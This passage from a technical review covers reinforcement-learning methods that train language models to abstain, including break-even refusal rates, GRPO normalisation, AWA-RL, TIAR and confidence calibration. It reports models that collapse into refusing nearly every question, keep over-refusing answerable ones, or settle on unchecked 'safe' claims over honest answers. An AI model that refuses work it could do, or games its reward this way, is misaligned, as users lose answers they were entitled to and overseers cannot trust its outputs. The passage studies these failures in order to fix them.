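| Bottman and Oblomkov, GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.37, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90 | 1–3%, 3%, 6%, at least 99% |
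| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH | 0.89* | 0.5, 0.91 | 6%, 34% |
| Search agents, cold start | 0.53 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 24%, 34%, 42%, 44% |
| Search agents, from scratch | 0.50* | 0.05, 0.2 | 99.9%, 92% |

A success rate above the break-even rate usually protected a model from collapse. Across the seven combinations of model and task in Bottman and Oblomkov, no run that started above the break-even rate collapsed. Most of these combinations used an unchecked claim as the safe option instead of "I don't know".

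They also changed the success rate within one model. On the harder version of their logic task, an attempt had to succeed about 72% of the time to earn as much as the safe option. The original model succeeded 66% of the time, and in three runs it ended up honest on only 20% to 47% of the relevant problems. After extra training that rewarded only answers a program could verify, the model succeeded 77% of the time, and three runs with the same rewards ended up honest on 78% to 82%. The extra training also made the model more reliable on the other half of the problems, so the success rate wasn't the only difference between the two sets of runs.

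The search agents trained from scratch seem to be an exception. Their initial success rate isn't known, but after ordinary training they answered correctly about half the time, ten times the break-even rate of 0.05.

Other exceptions kept answering even though their success rates were below the break-even rate. TruthRL at a break-even rate of 0.75, the cold-start search agents at 0.6 and 0.8, and the MATH model at 0.91 all answered more than half of the questions. The average success rate shows only whether answering everything earns more than refusing everything. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get right can earn more than either by answering those and refusing the rest.

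Che and colleagues offer two reasons why TruthRL avoided collapse. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can shift the effective break-even rate to 0.5 when answers become rare, but TruthRL's default rate is already 0.5, so this shift would not change it. The training data may also have been easy enough that answering every question earned more reward than refusing every question. Both reasons fit the default run with documents, but neither explains the run with a refusal reward of 0.5.

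The second reason also does not easily explain the results without documents. In that setting, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B started with success rates of 47% and 39% on CRAG, both below the break-even rate. After training, they abstained on 45% and 66% of the questions, respectively, and were right on 70% and 74% of their attempts. These rates come from test questions, and the training questions may have been easier.

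### Telling good questions from bad ones

A better predictor may be how well the model can tell which questions it will get right. Granite seems to have been poor at this on the medical questions. When the refusal reward rose from −0.25 to 0, it abstained on 71 more of every 100 questions, which removed about 31 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Random abstention would have removed about 35 of each. TruthRL at a refusal reward of 0.5 had a higher break-even rate, but only 29% of its additional abstentions relative to the binary-reward model replaced correct answers.

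This fits the earlier explanation that refusals spread from hard questions to easy ones that the model treats as similar. Web pages might help a model trained with TruthRL distinguish hard questions from easy ones, as documents seemed to do for models trained with R-Tuning.

This explanation is weakened by the fact that these figures come from trained models. A model that has collapsed necessarily looks unselective, even if it could have been selective at the start. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would measure, before training, how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones, and then check whether that predicts the outcome.

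### Starting refusals and earlier training

When a model rarely refuses, training has few refusals to reinforce, as Granite's behaviour on MATH suggests. But the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Che and colleagues trained rarely refused at the start and still collapsed. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered only 51% of its answerable questions at the start, because the prompt offered a way to abstain, and it collapsed just as quickly. The models also differed in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting refusal rate either.

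Zhang, Fan and colleagues kept the refusal reward at 0.2 but changed the training before reinforcement learning, and the cold start prevented the collapse. This is strong evidence that the starting point matters, but a cold start changes several things at once. It teaches the agent to search and to follow the required format, and it contains no refusals. The supervised stages that Jha and colleagues used also changed the model's skill and its willingness to refuse.

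### Normalisation and the size of the reward

The earlier calculation would predict the search agents' collapse at 0.05 if dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies a tiny refusal reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a refusal reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, it answered nearly every question. At −0.9, where the break-even rate is only 0.05, the share it answered dropped sharply. Raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference.

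The experiments used groups of five responses, so one refusal alongside four wrong answers has an advantage of +2 at any refusal reward above −1. That could explain both the sudden drop and the flat stretch after it. In the larger comparison of three models on three datasets, average abstention was 44.6%, 44.2% and 44.6% at refusal rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, even though the break-even rate rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

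A shortage of questions with success rates between 0.25 and 0.75 could explain only part of the flat stretch. A model often either knows a fact or doesn't, so few questions may fall in that range, and even an ideal model would then hardly change its behaviour. But with a refusal reward of 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B answered 47% of the Natural Questions test and got only 62% of those answers right, so it would have earned more by refusing every question.

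Normalisation alone doesn't determine whether a model collapses. Wei and colleagues divided by the standard deviation and their models kept answering, while Bottman and Oblomkov, and Che and colleagues, left out the division and still saw collapse. None of these studies trained the same language model to abstain with and without the division, which would test its effect directly.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

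A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 does not always prevent collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov used one, and their GSM8K model still collapsed at the highest penalty for errors. The KL penalty may therefore not explain the difference between Zhang, Fan and colleagues, who removed it, and Wei and colleagues, who kept it at the same weight.

Che and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty on its own, but only in simulations. The collapse followed almost the same course across a hundredfold range of strengths. They also show that comparing the two models in the opposite direction would make the penalty grow without limit as answers disappear, so some answers would remain.

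Zhang, Fan and colleagues used a different safeguard, which kept the randomness of the agent's output above a minimum. It didn't prevent the collapse, possibly because an agent can vary the wording of its reasoning and searches while always ending in a refusal.

### Task length and the length of training

Task length alone doesn't seem to explain why the search agents and TruthRL had different results. The search agents could take up to 20 turns, while TruthRL answered in a single response, but the cold-start agents kept answering on the same long task, and other models collapsed on short ones. None of these studies isolated the effect of task length.

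Whether a run counts as collapsed can also depend on how long it is trained. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, without dividing by the standard deviation. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 times the reward for a correct one, abstention on the easier puzzles reached 97% around step 80, so a researcher who stopped at step 100 might have reported a collapse. By step 300, abstention on the easier puzzles was back to 10%, while on the harder ones it stayed above 95%.

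The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up refusing everything and earned nothing. Under the same scoring, the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 per puzzle, so the same starting model could have learned to earn much more. The two runs differed only in the size of the penalty, but comparing them can't show why one recovered and the other didn't.

Their MATH results may also make training look more stable than it was. They used reward on validation problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so a model that collapsed late in training could still look successful.

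## Does varying the refusal reward solve the problem?

With a fixed refusal reward, a model gets the same reward for declining a question it nearly always solves as for declining one it never solves. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive reward called Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or AWA-RL. The reward for refusing is larger on questions the model usually gets wrong and smaller on those it usually gets right.

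### Paying by the question

Before training the agent to refuse, Zhang and colleagues take a version that doesn't abstain, run it on the training questions and record its success rate *p* on each one. They raise any estimate below 0.05 to 0.05. During training, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a refusal earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. A lower γ makes refusing less rewarding on every question. At γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.04 on a question with a success rate of 0.8 and 0.45 on one with a success rate of 0.05.

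A correct answer still earns 1, so answering earns *p* on average. At γ = 0.2, answering and refusing therefore earn the same when *p* is about 0.25. Zhang and colleagues instead treat *p*^γ as the expected reward for answering, which would put the break-even rate at about 0.03, but that would require a correct answer to earn more than 1.

A fixed refusal reward of 0.25 has almost the same break-even rate, so a model that maximised its expected reward would behave almost identically under both. The two schemes differ in how much each choice affects the reward.

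| Success rate | Adaptive refusal reward, γ = 0.2 | Gain from answering, adaptive | Gain from answering, fixed 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | +0.76 | +0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | +0.23 | +0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The wider gap on easy questions means that training discourages refusing them more strongly. In a group of 16 responses with 12 correct answers, three wrong ones and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is −1.26 under the fixed reward and −1.66 under the adaptive one. This should help to stop refusals from spreading to easy questions. But the gap on hard questions also widens, which strengthens the pressure to refuse that spreads from them. With one correct answer, 14 wrong ones and one refusal, the refusal's advantage rises from +0.70 to +1.39.

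### A correction for the whole batch

AWA-RL also adjusts the reward according to how often the agent refuses. The expected refusal rate *m* for a batch is the average of 1 − *p*^γ over its questions. If *R* is a question's refusal reward from the formula above and *h* is the share of responses in the batch that refuse, the adjusted reward is

$$R-\frac{h-m}{1-m}(R+1)\ \text{ if } h\ge m, \qquad R+\frac{m-h}{m}(1-R)\ \text{ if } h<m.$$

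If the expected rate is 20% and the agent refuses 60% of the time, it is halfway from the expected rate to 100%, so a refusal reward of 0.24 falls halfway to −1, reaching −0.38. Refusing now earns less than a wrong answer. In a group of 15 refusals and one answer, the answer gets an advantage of +3.9 even if it is wrong. Under a fixed positive refusal reward, it would have to be correct to get that advantage. This probably explains how AWA-RL avoids total collapse, though the lower reward has to take effect early, because a group of 16 refusals still has no differences in reward to learn from.

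The correction is equally large when the agent refuses too rarely. If the agent refuses only 2% of the time when the expected rate is 20%, refusing a question it solves 80% of the time earns 0.90 instead of 0.04. The break-even rate of 0.25 therefore applies only while the agent refuses about as often as expected. The expected rate also differs from the best policy's refusal rate. If every question in a batch had a success rate of 0.5, the best policy at γ = 0.2 would refuse none of them, but the correction would push the refusal rate toward 13%.

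Zhang and colleagues average the excess refusal rate with its values from earlier steps and round it to the nearest tenth to keep the reward stable. Refusal rates settled within 20 to 30 training steps.

### More correct answers at the same error rate

The table compares the adaptive reward with fixed rewards from a cold start, averaged over the three test sets. Wrong answers are again the remainder after correct answers and abstentions.

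| Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

The model trained with the adaptive reward (γ = 0.2) answered 4.1 more questions per 100 correctly than the model trained with the fixed reward of 0.2, at almost the same error rate. About 13% of its added abstentions replaced a correct answer, compared with 28% for the fixed-reward model. It gave more correct answers on all three test sets, with the largest gain, 5.6 points, on MuSiQue. The overall difference is well above the 0.8 points that separated two cold-start runs with no effective refusal reward.

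However, the adaptive reward's advantage over fixed rewards shrinks as the agent becomes more cautious. A developer could reach error rates between those of two fixed-reward agents by sending some questions to one and the rest to the other. Compared with this mixture, the adaptive reward gains about four correct answers per 100 questions at γ = 0.2 but only about one at γ = 0.5 or 1, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. If a wrong answer is as harmful as a correct one is useful, the best adaptive agent has a net score of 29.9 and the best fixed-reward agent 29.7.

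Zhang and colleagues also chose γ = 0.2 based on results on the same test questions, which somewhat favours the adaptive method. They did not try any fixed reward between 0 and 0.2 from a cold start, and one in that range might have done better.

When the agent was trained from scratch, even a fixed reward of 0.05 had stopped it from answering, but with the adaptive reward it still answered some questions at every γ. At γ = 0.2 it got 45.9% of the questions right and 29.5% wrong. That was 3.4 points fewer right answers and 19.5 points fewer wrong ones than in the run with no reward for refusing.

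At γ = 1, accuracy was only 32.2%. The agent's correct answers fell by 17.1 points and its wrong answers by 17.2, about the same as if it had abstained at random. So even when the adaptive formula prevents collapse, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will abstain mainly on questions it would get wrong.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test the per-question reward without the batch correction, or the batch correction with a fixed reward. The correction may well have prevented the collapse, since the formula alone can give a reward of up to 0.45 for a refusal at γ = 0.2, and 0.05 was enough to cause a collapse.

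### Estimates that go out of date

The method needs an extra pass over the training questions, and γ has to be tuned for each model and dataset. It also measures the success rates only once and doesn't update them as the agent improves.

Apart from the batch correction, each question's refusal reward is fixed at its break-even rate once training begins. A question with an estimated success rate of 0.4 has a refusal reward of 0.17, so answering remains the better choice even if the agent gets somewhat worse at it. A question with an estimate of 0.05 has a refusal reward of 0.45, so refusing still gives a higher expected reward even if practice on similar questions raises the agent's success rate on it to 0.4. The agent has the most to learn on questions with low estimates, but it also has to improve most on them before answering becomes the better choice.

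Zhang and colleagues also point out that language models tend to know less about minority cultures and to work less well in languages with little training data. A reward tied to past success would be higher for refusing questions about those cultures or in those languages, so the people who ask them could get "not enough information" more often than other users.

### Estimating success from the current group

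*TIAR* avoids both the extra pass and the outdated estimates by calculating the success rate, *p*, from the group that GRPO has just sampled, as the share of attempted answers that are correct. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the refusal reward could then be set to 1 − 2*p*, but changing one reward in a group also changes the mean and standard deviation that set every other response's advantage. On hard questions, the higher refusal reward reduces the advantage of correct answers. In a trial of this version, average accuracy fell from 67.07% to 66.31%.

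The final method keeps the original rewards and computes the advantages as usual, then adds λ(1 − 2*p*) to the advantage of each refusal. The default value of λ is 1. In the group of four with one correct answer, two wrong ones and one refusal, *p* is 1/3 and the refusal's advantage rises from +0.30 to +0.63.

The added term always has the same sign as the refusal's existing advantage, so it strengthens a group's effect on the refusal rate but never reverses it. In a group with seven refusals and one wrong answer, each refusal's advantage goes from +0.38 to +1.38, which could speed up a collapse. If the one answer is correct, each refusal's advantage goes from −0.38 to −1.38, which would speed up a recovery.

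Pan and colleagues, who developed TIAR, trained two 8-billion-parameter models for 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench. The Llama model trained with TIAR had a higher F1 score for abstention than the version trained with a fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If a coin toss decided each dataset, a result at least that good would occur about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with the fixed reward.

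Setting λ to 0.3 gave worse results than setting it to 0 or 1. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, accuracy was 37% at λ = 0.3, compared with 54% and 55% at the other two settings. If the adjustment really helped, the benefit should not disappear in the middle of the range. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain both the dip and the small gain.

### Knowledge labels that didn't help

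Wei and colleagues tried a cruder variation in TruthRL. On questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, they gave a reward of 1 for a refusal and −1 for anything else. Other questions kept the rewards of 1, 0 and −1. This change made the results slightly worse, although a higher reward for refusing seems sensible when a developer knows which questions are beyond the model.

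| Training reward | Correct, four-test average | Wrong, four-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Binary with knowledge labels | 50.0% | 38.3% |
| Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Three-valued with knowledge labels | 42.1% | 18.9% |

Wei and colleagues blame the labels for staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes. GRPO's arithmetic supports this and suggests that the labels could hardly have helped. On a labelled question where every response is a refusal or a wrong answer, the label raises the reward for refusing from 0 to 1, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change.

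The label changes the advantages only when the model has learned to answer the question. A correct answer then earns −1, so training discourages it. With a binary reward, the labels distinguish refusals from wrong answers, which would otherwise earn the same reward, and they cut errors by more than nine points.

The same cancellation limits AWA-RL, which also divides by the standard deviation. But Zhang and colleagues removed the questions that the agent never solved, so their groups would more often have contained a correct answer, and in those groups the size of the refusal reward matters.

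### Rewarding attempts first and cutting the pay later

A reward can also vary over time. If a model collapses because it stops attempting answers before it gets good at them, a developer could reward attempts heavily at first and lower that reward once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend this schedule. They would lower the reward when the model succeeds often enough that attempts would still bring a higher average reward than the safe option.

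They tested it on their logic tasks, where the safe option was an unchecked claim. In one run, attempts initially earned three times as much reward as the safe claim on average. After 100 steps, the model's success rate had risen from 77% to 87%. They then cut the reward for attempts to a level at which the untrained model's attempts would have earned 5% less than the safe claim. The model stayed honest on 89% to 99% of the relevant problems for the next 100 steps. In four runs that used the lower reward from the start, honesty first fell to between 6% and 48%.

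Improvement in the model's attempts made the transition to a lower refusal reward smoother, but honesty could recover without it. When random rewards replaced the checker in the generous phase, the success rate stayed at 76%. Honesty fell to 29% after the refusal reward was cut, then recovered to 83%.

Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try the schedule on abstention, where it would mean starting with a small penalty for wrong answers and raising it later. Their GSM8K runs suggest that this would be of limited help. With the smallest penalty, accuracy rose to about 79%. That is above the 75% break-even rate, at which the model kept answering anyway, but below the 90% rate, at which it collapsed. By their own rule, the developer could not have moved to the penalty with the 90% break-even rate after 100 steps.

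### Paying for a useful refusal

Liang and colleagues vary the reward with the quality of the refusal when training their 3-billion-parameter model, Abstain-R1. If a problem defines only *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*, "I don't know" is a correct response, but pointing out that *y* is undefined is more helpful. Refusing an unanswerable question earns 0.3, and a refusal that also identifies what is missing earns 1. A small verifier model compares the explanation with a reference. Refusing an answerable question earns −1, and answering it incorrectly earns 0.

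| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No reward for explaining | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

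The extra reward for explaining raised the share of useful refusals by only about five percentage points. Most of the model's ability to explain its refusals came from the supervised stage, in which it copied worked examples from DeepSeek-V3. Without that stage, the model refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but correctly explained only 8.5%.

Abstain-R1 got more answerable questions right than the untrained model. Relative to the last row, though, training on unanswerable questions led to about 20 more refusals and ten fewer correct answers per 100 answerable questions, so over-refusal remained high despite the penalty. Much of this over-refusal began before reinforcement learning, since the model already refused 17.3% of answerable questions after the supervised stage.

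Prompting can achieve much of this without training. Liang and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five worked examples, one of them unanswerable. The model refused 66.2% of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained 60.1%. It also made fewer false refusals than Abstain-R1.

Like the other rewards for spotting unanswerable questions, this one gives the model no reason to refuse hard questions that do have answers.

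### Letting the user choose the risk

With all of the rewards so far, the developer decides how cautious the model should be. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to let the user decide this for each question. They first put a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and penalised wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*), drawing a new threshold for every training example. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at a threshold of zero.

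They had more success when the model gave an answer together with its confidence *s* that the answer was right. A simple rule then withholds the answer if *s* is below the user's threshold. They derived the training reward by averaging over all possible thresholds, which gives 2*s* − *s*² for a correct answer and −*s*² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is

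$$2sq - s^2,$$

which is highest when *s* = *q*. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average by stating 70% and only 0.45 by stating 90%.

Because the model always produces an answer during training, it can't settle into refusing and stop practising. It could still have too little incentive to improve on hard questions, though. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is *q*², where *q* is its success rate. Raising the success rate from 0 to 10% therefore adds only 0.01, compared with 0.1 under a binary reward. Che and colleagues, whose remedy for collapse is similar, conclude that correctness should carry more weight than calibration. This would restore the incentive to improve from zero.

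Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Their main measure is based on how much the ratio of correct to wrong answers improves when the system withholds low-confidence answers. They take the logarithm of that improvement and average it over confidence thresholds. One version of the model scored 0.806, and GPT-5, which was only prompted for its confidence, scored 0.207. If the logarithm is natural, withholding answers raised the ratio about 2.2-fold for the small model and 1.2-fold for GPT-5.

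This doesn't make the small model more useful than GPT-5, which solved 68% of the problems while the small model solved about 39%. But the training didn't lower accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, after which the same small model solved 36.1%.

On these problems, PPO's second network, which learns to predict the reward during ordinary training, did better than a model trained to state its confidence. The network scored 1.202 when Wu and colleagues used its predictions as confidence. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, stated confidence did better, scoring 0.411 to the second network's 0.211. The model that stated its confidence also separated right from wrong answers on SimpleQA better than the untrained model did, but it was badly overconfident. It got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its confidence was off by about 46 percentage points on average.

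*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* revisits the threshold in the prompt and attributes its failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In most groups, this division gives a penalty of 0.11 (for a 10% threshold) the same effect as a penalty of 9 (for a 90% threshold). When He and colleagues removed the division, the model learned to respond to the threshold. When they restored it and changed nothing else, the refusal rates for different thresholds were nearly the same again. This is good evidence that the division can prevent the size of a reward from affecting what the model learns.

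Without the division, the large penalties at high thresholds made training unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − *t*)^*b* and raised *b* steadily from 0 to 1 during training. Unlike the schedule for logic tasks, this changes the strength of the signal but not the break-even rate. Keeping *b* at 0 made the refusal rate swing sharply, while keeping it at 1 meant the model barely responded to the threshold during training.

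With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%, averaged over eight tests. The share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore offer a range of caution that would otherwise require several models, although its accuracy at the higher threshold was still below the 90% the user had asked for.

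The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter model missed the requested precision by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as a model trained with a binary reward. It refused more questions, so it made fewer errors, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable, whatever threshold the user had set.
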